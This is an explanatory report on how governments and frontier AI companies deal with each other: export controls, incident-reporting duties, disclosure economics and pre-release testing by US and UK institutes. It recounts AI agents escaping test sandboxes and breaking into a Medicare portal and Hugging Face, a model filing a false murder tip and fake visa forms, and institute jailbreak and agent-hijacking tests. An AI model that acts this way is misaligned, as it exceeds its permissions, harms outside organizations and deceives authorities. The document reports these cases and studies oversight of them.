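# Relations between governments and frontier AI companies

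## Why governments and frontier AI companies deal with each other

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model is software that learns its abilities from huge amounts of data, using huge amounts of computing power, whereas older programs followed rules written by a person. Few companies can afford to train the leading models. American frontier companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

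The executive branch, which carries out law and policy, handles most of a government's dealings with frontier AI companies. It includes the head of government, the ministries and the agencies, and is separate from the legislature, which writes the laws, and the courts, which rule on them. In the United States, the executive branch is the president and the departments and agencies under him.

Governments and frontier AI companies had much less to discuss a few years ago. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, published by WPXI in December 2026, reported that two years earlier people knew AI best for looking things up and making pictures, but that the leading models were now solving long problems on their own and had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Such models interest both officials who defend computer networks and officials who want to break into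 other people's networks.

### What each side has

A frontier AI company has the model, the people who built it and, at first, sole knowledge of what it can do. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to Business Standard's *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The company talked to the US government about these abilities, but Anthropic itself held back a broad release and limited access to about 40 technology companies.

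Governments also have less expertise in frontier AI than the companies do. The US Commerce Department has a small testing centre for frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people think the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington. Some of the government's experts come from the companies themselves. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

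Governments have resources that are hard for companies to buy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper addressed to Washington, lists several that no private company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, secure computing environments, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. The weapons expertise matters because a company cannot judge alone whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent. Its staff can question the model, but much of the information they would need to check its answers is secret. OpenAI has a stake in the matter. In the same paper, it asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety and proposes leaving the decision to release a model with its developer.

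The state is also a large customer. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*. The companies also need things the state controls, such as permits and power connections for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which models train and run. Many communities object to data centres because of electricity costs. Trump repeated his support for building them quickly in the same week he signed an accord with the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

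Export controls may give companies an even stronger reason to deal with governments, because no company can keep chips away from a foreign rival by itself. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly backed three bills that would tighten controls on such exports.

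### Information asymmetry

Information asymmetry here means that a company knows more about its models than the officials who must make decisions about them. Economists use the term for markets such as used cars, where the seller knows more about a car's condition than the buyer. Officials have a harder time getting an independent assessment than a car buyer, who can hire a mechanic.

Suppose an official has to decide whether to warn banks about a new model that only its maker has used. She has the maker's description and perhaps a demonstration, but she can't check either, and the maker has a commercial interest in what she believes. If the maker exaggerates the risk, she alarms the banks for nothing. If the maker misses a risk or keeps quiet about one, she doesn't warn them and they stay exposed.

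On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The Fed supervises those banks, but it then went at least three months without access to the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions started patching their systems. The warning may well have been right, but the Fed could not test it on the model itself. JPMorgan Chase belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early use of the model, so at least one large bank was better placed to study the danger than its own supervisor. The Fed declined to comment and may have gained access since.

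A second case comes from cryptography, a field that states used to regard as their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, following disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. That same week the White House said that the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both statements can be true, since an upgrade can be urgent simply because it takes years. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency already knew what the companies had found.

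The knowledge gap is probably widest for work that never leaves the company. OpenAI concedes in its paper that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. The companies' own knowledge is also limited. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours mandatory audits, told WPXI that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

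### How the atomic bomb was different

American officials did not have this problem with the atomic bomb. From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it. The government paid the whole bill, about $2 billion then and somewhere above $30 billion in today's money. It owned the main plants and laboratories and decided who could know what. Private firms such as DuPont ran some of the plants, but under contract and for a single customer. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and made information about weapon design secret by default. The people who understood the weapon worked for the state. (That did not mean every official knew. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.)

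Private investors provide most of the money for frontier AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* called the sale the biggest initial offering in history. Offerings are usually ranked by money raised, so Anthropic's would have exceeded the roughly $29 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. That is a sum of the same order as the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, and more than a hundred times the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. With a contract that small, the Pentagon can make requests as a customer, but it doesn't direct the research.

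AI companies now also supply the government. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum directing the security agencies to arrange with the companies for agency staff to have wide use of the best models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agencies have to obtain these models from companies, whereas the Army already controlled the atomic bomb in 1945.

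The contrast is only partial, because public money paid for a good deal of early AI research. Encryption is a closer precedent than the atomic bomb. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), private developers wrote encryption software, the US government tried to control it through export law, and the disputes of the 1990s settled that export controls can apply to intangible code. The Congressional Research Service instead compares AI to sensors, lasers and avionics, which governments already control because they have both civilian and military uses.

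### The American offices

Seven US offices come up repeatedly in dealings with the companies.

- The White House sets policy, and the president's executive orders direct the agencies.
- The Commerce Department licenses exports and houses CAISSI, the companies' main point of contact for government testing.
- The Pentagon, which Trump has also named the Department of War, buys models for military use and defends its own networks.
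- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, assesses models' cyber abilities against a secret benchmark.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, issues binding directives for the defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and local utilities.
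- The director of national intelligence heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and is investigating several AI companies.

Other departments have smaller roles. The Treasury is responsible for forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its own AI cases (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

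The leader among them has kept changing. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It will deal with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that he has never been an AI researcher or run a technology company. A week later, news broke of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White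 House*.

### Voluntary and compulsory arrangements

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement without breaking any law. A compulsory one has a penalty behind it.

Most of the American arrangements are formally voluntary. The June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites companies to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and explicitly rules out any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord six companies signed with Trump in September has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". A president can also rescind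 executive orders, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he took office.

The US government can compel AI companies in several ways. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and prosecutors can bring charges under computer-crime law. The Pentagon can formally declare a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars the supplier's products from Pentagon contracts and from its contractors' work. It did this to Anthropic in 2026. Export licensing has been the quickest tool.

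On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to two of its models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released widely that week. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

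Lutnick cited two powers, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out. A 2018 statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where goods might end up with military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. Neither power had been applied to the use of a running model before. Hoefer thinks export law is awkward to apply here, because it developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, and it is not obvious what someone exports when a user abroad types in a question.

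Lutnick's reasons for acting are less clear. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the episode to a phone call from Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Another company had reported getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic called the matter a narrow misunderstanding, and a security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. According to one single-source report, officials worried that a group linked to China had used Mythos. CAISSI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. If so, information asymmetry was only part of the problem, because the government had its own test results and the people deciding made little use of them.

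Since June it has been hard to tell whether companies' cooperation with the government is voluntary or compulsory. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5. On the same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. No law required this, but the developer had just watched a competitor go offline for two weeks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June framework "voluntary in form", which seems about right. One of the three main bills that members of Congress have drafted would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues go further than Ropes & Gray and say this bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

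### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary commitments on safety to the Biden White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs an executive order that obliges developers of the largest models to report to the government.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States each announce an AI safety institute.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give the US institute access to major new models.
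- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames its institute and drops the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) recalls.
- July 2025: the Pentagon awards Anthropic its $200 million contract.
- February 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.
- 7 April 2026: Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs about Mythos Preview.
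- 5 May 2026: the Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary pre-release access.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic switches off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the export directive.
- 26 June 2026: the Commerce Department lets trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.
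- July 2026: a large number of AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 5 November 2026: the Justice Department announces its AI task force.
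- 30 November 2026: Amodei calls for a government power to halt AI development temporarily.
- 3 December 2026: the Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

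## What companies tell governments, and when

Officials learn about frontier models from the companies in five main ways: legally required reports, notices after accidents, private briefings, published safety reports and, sometimes, disclosures that employees make without the company's approval. Notices after accidents got the most attention in 2026 because models being tested were repeatedly found on other people's computers.

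Most of those notices came late, sometimes because the company didn't know what its model had done, and sometimes because it knew but had not yet told anyone. A legal deadline can make a company report sooner once it knows about a problem, but it does little to help the company find out sooner.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

From 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, an executive order by President Biden required companies to report to the US government on their frontier models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence and lets the government demand information from companies about what they can produce. Biden could therefore impose the requirement, and Trump could end it, without a new law from Congress.

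The order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A leading AI chip of that time could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would have taken almost four months to reach that threshold. Outside estimates put the models then on the market below it. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

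Companies had to report their training plans, their defences against model theft and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024) reported that they also had to declare the computing systems on which they could train such models. Under a companion plan, US cloud companies would have told the government when foreign customers trained powerful models with possible malicious uses. In September 2024 the department proposed that developers report every quarter, but it never finalised the rule.

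Officials had few ways to check what the companies told them. They received the companies' own test results, and the new institute at the Commerce Department tested models only when the companies agreed. The order also set no deadline for reporting an accident.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

No federal duty has replaced Biden's, but California, New York and the European Union have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both keep the 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting accidents with such models, so the EU deadlines below come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply.

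| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
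| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Wherever a company is based, its reporting deadline runs from when it learns of something it must report. A company that rarely reviews its test records will therefore rarely miss a deadline, because it will discover less that it has to report.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Most of it concerns death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A false visa application falls well outside this definition. The Medicare break-in probably does too, although the EU code's five-day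 limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to fit it well.

The EU's AI Act may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, and a company can run a model internally for months before that. California addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and the emergency-management office that receives them isn't set up to test models itself.

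### Briefings, published reports and employees

A company that briefs a government privately chooses what to say, when and to whom. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had briefed the White House on cases involving federal, state and local agencies and had notified each agency, which is about as complete as such briefings get.

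A meeting can also pass without the subject coming up. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the Medicare break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's security team had written the incident up weeks before. (Altman may not have known about it himself.)

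Written accounts can at least be compared with later evidence. Anthropic wrote to Congress about cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, blaming a badly configured test and reporting no sign of misaligned goals in the model. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, wrote that Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Members of Congress had no way to check the original explanation when they read it.

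Companies also publish reports, usually when they release a model and sometimes after an accident. Officials see these at the same time as journalists and competitors, and the company decides how much to leave out. Anthropic didn't name the agency whose website had received a practice form in its report of 9 October 2026, and the State Department supplied the number of visa applications separately, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

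Outside reviewers help a little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said his company would bring in third-party evaluators who could report incidents, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

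Employees can tell officials things that their company would rather not disclose. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". NPR reported that lawmakers from both parties responded. Coxon gave an insider's judgment of how fast the models were improving and how poorly anyone could control them, which is hard for officials to check without documents.

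SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel. Coxon's warning was about the direction of the whole industry, so it would not clearly qualify as a report of a specific danger.

### Who knew what in 2026

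Four incidents from 2026 have dates precise enough to compare.

| Incident | Model acted | Company knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 21 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
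| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August (year of the August batch disputed) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

**The Medicare portal breach** is the best documented of the four cases, because almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it were tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

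OpenAI recorded the incident eight weeks after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and wrote to Australia four weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and reached the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They handled it as they would any bug report. After a weekend, they began checking whether the flaw was real. On 15 September they confirmed it, rated the impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

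The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had not thought to involve the institute until a ministerial aide asked. By then, staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the incident first. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents abroad and promised to publish new ones within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

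A ministerial briefing of 18 September still called the incident "low impact". Five days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York, called the situation "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Both judgments are defensible, because OpenAI had found no sign that its agent reached patient records, a security team's first concern, while Albanese was responding to a foreign company's software inside a government system and a three-month wait to hear about it.

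Hugging Face reported an intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned the report and described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but could not identify whose agent it was. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

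OpenAI had found out about the attack when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Willison (2026) reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The White House therefore knew by that date, and may have known earlier.

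OpenAI had earlier chances to tell someone. The Next Web reported that in late May an OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and that a June alert didn't stop the evaluation. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also found that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. These were near misses, and none of the deadlines in force would clearly have required OpenAI to report them. OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August. By September it was clear that the attack had been much larger than OpenAI first reported, according to NPR, and outside researchers had found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

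**The police tip and the visa forms.** OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had compromised real organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to milder cases and found the visa forms.

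Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip described a sighting of someone matching a description near the scene. A spam filter caught it, so the police had it in their files for 11 weeks without knowing what it was. They called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reported. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. The company told the police nine days later, whereas OpenAI had taken 29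 days to tell Australia.

Anthropic found the visa applications in late September too, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The department processed none of the 20 applications. Sources disagree about when the agents filed them. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, put all 20 between May and August 2026. PJ Media dated 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean they went unnoticed on a federal website for more than a year.

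### A model of voluntary disclosure

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when a seller withholds information only he has, buyers can infer that it is unfavorable. To apply this to AI, suppose that a company's safety, q, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. The company knows q and can prove it for free. Officials can't see q, so they assume that a silent company is as safe as the average silent company.

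If every company stayed silent, their average score would be 50, and those above 50 would do better by proving their scores. The remaining silent companies would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would come forward too. This unravelling continues until only the lowest-scoring company has nothing to gain by disclosing its score.

Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in 1982. Call it c, in the same points as q, and suppose that companies below some level t stay silent. Their average is t/2. A company exactly at t must do equally well either way, so

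t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

At c = 20, the least safe 40% of companies, those below 40, stay silent, and officials rate them all at 20. A company at 45 discloses because it ends up with 45 − 20 = 25, which is more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. A company at 35 would end up with only 15 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, even though officials then think it is less safe than it is. Once c reaches 50, no company discloses.

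The unravelling argument assumes that the company knows q, but AI companies sometimes don't, so officials can't simply treat silence as a bad sign and try to make disclosure easier. Anthropic didn't know about its three break-ins until it searched, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face what its own agents had done. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop even when disclosure costs nothing, if outsiders can't tell whether a silent seller knows anything. Services Australia had no reason to draw any conclusion from OpenAI's silence in July, because it did not know there was anything to disclose.

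Another assumption of the model is that a disclosure is true and complete. Officials would have to verify this, and early accounts of both companies' incidents needed correcting.

A company that has had a worse accident has more to fear from disclosing it, which makes the worst cases less likely to be reported. After the Hugging Face attack, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit". The June export directive against Anthropic had also followed a report of a way to bypass its model's safeguards. A developer that finds such a flaw in its own model might reasonably wonder how the government would respond to a report of it.

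### The proposal for mandatory federal reporting

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's report the day it came out. It said companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repeat, and that this "is not optional". It called reporting a national security duty but did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what sanctions might follow, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A company can't easily tell from the statement what counts as an incident or how many days it has to report one.

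The task force is now considering whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to its charter as reported by Hindustan Times. The task force's recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027.

Jay Clayton, who heads it, argued on 17 October that a timely and comprehensive process would let companies and agencies spot harms and coordinate their response. He gave the visa applications as his example. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk.

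The Medicare timeline supports him more strongly than the visa forms do. The flaw in the portal stayed open for 12 weeks, during which others could have found it, and Services Australia closed the site the day it confirmed the problem. Prompt notice can also help other developers find their own accidents. Anthropic reviewed its test runs because OpenAI had made its report public.

A fine makes silence less attractive in Jovanovic's model. The expected penalty for silence, F, is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The company at the threshold now gets t − c from disclosing and t/2 − F from staying silent, so t = 2(c − F). With c = 20, an expected penalty of 15 shrinks the silent group from 40% of companies to 10%, and a penalty of 20 reduces it to zero. But F is small when detection is unlikely. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police had noticed anything wrong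 before the companies told them, and a small chance of paying $1 million matters little to a company of this size.

The hardest objection to answer is that a deadline that starts at discovery punishes companies for finding problems. Anthropic's embarrassment in October came from a voluntary search. A law could require regular searches or protect companies that come forward, as American aviation does for pilots. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a gentler approach for AI, with a public database of voluntary incident reports and a voluntary record of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and near misses (Barnabi, 2024, *Growth of AI makes legislation necessary to expand safety measures*).

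Someone also has to decide what companies must report. Companies run billions of tests, and a duty as broad as Clayton's example would cover every stray web form, while one as narrow as California's would miss the Medicare portal. OpenAI's wish to investigate first has some merit, since early accounts are often wrong, but a short first notice followed by a fuller report would address that concern, and the EU code already works this way.

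Clayton wants the government informed without "holding people back" from new developments, and the charter has the task force study the effects of excessive regulation. Some Democrats worry instead that the initiative will do too little. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, Hindustan Times reported. A federal law could also have drawbacks if it overrides state law. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that thezvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

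The Trump administration might not need Congress to start requiring accident reports. Biden's lawyers concluded that the Defense Production Act gave the government enough authority to make companies report their training runs and test results, and Trump's could try the same argument for accidents.

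## How government institutes test unreleased models

A company can only report what it has found, and several of the accidents of 2026 went unreported because nobody had looked. Testing lets officials examine a model themselves, sometimes before any customer has used it. CAISSI does this for the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for Britain. Both institutes need the companies' permission. They have found serious flaws that companies then fixed, but examples of their findings delaying or stopping a release are much harder to find.

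### One test from agreement to repair

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and use other software on a person's behalf. Both institutes tested it, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work.

US testing was based on memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do, and courts usually can't enforce it. The institute was to get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to ANSI (2024), the American standards body. The government did not publish the texts, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't check how much time the testers get or what happens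 when the institute and a company disagree.

A tester using the ordinary interface can only send requests and read answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, she can't tell whether it lacks the information or its safeguards blocked the answer. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Internal documents also help, because a tester who knows how a safeguard works can target its weak points.

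For UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI supplied models without some of their guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off individual protections on request, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, used it to learn the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version.

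CAISI chose to look for security flaws that an outsider could use against a customer, while UK AISI chose to look for universal jailbreaks. These are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a whole range of forbidden requests, in this case about biology.

CAISI found two new flaws in an OpenAI agent. Its staff thought at first that other protections made both useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

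The British work took longer and went in rounds. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. They met roughly every week from May until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers could also measure progress by how much effort an attack took. Near the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

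OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no findings and refers readers to the two companies' websites. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, although it confirms that the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Still, a company has little reason to invent a report that outsiders took over its product in half of their attempts.

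Scoring gets harder when a model acts over many steps. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who has co-written a paper on testing agents, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who only checks that the agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. AP reported that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

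### What the institutes cannot see or compel

Neither institute can demand a model or hold back a release. The company decides which version to hand over, when, and with which documents. If it declines to share a prototype safeguard or switch off a filter, the testers have to work without the safeguard or with the filter on.

Testing before release also leaves out how a company uses its models internally. Officials testing OpenAI's next product would probably have learned nothing about the internal agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal. To learn about that agent, CAISI would have needed to see the company's own training and evaluation runs.

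Governments also have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily people can find it. Governments would then judge companies by a standard the companies wrote, though no government seems to have an alternative ready.

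### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

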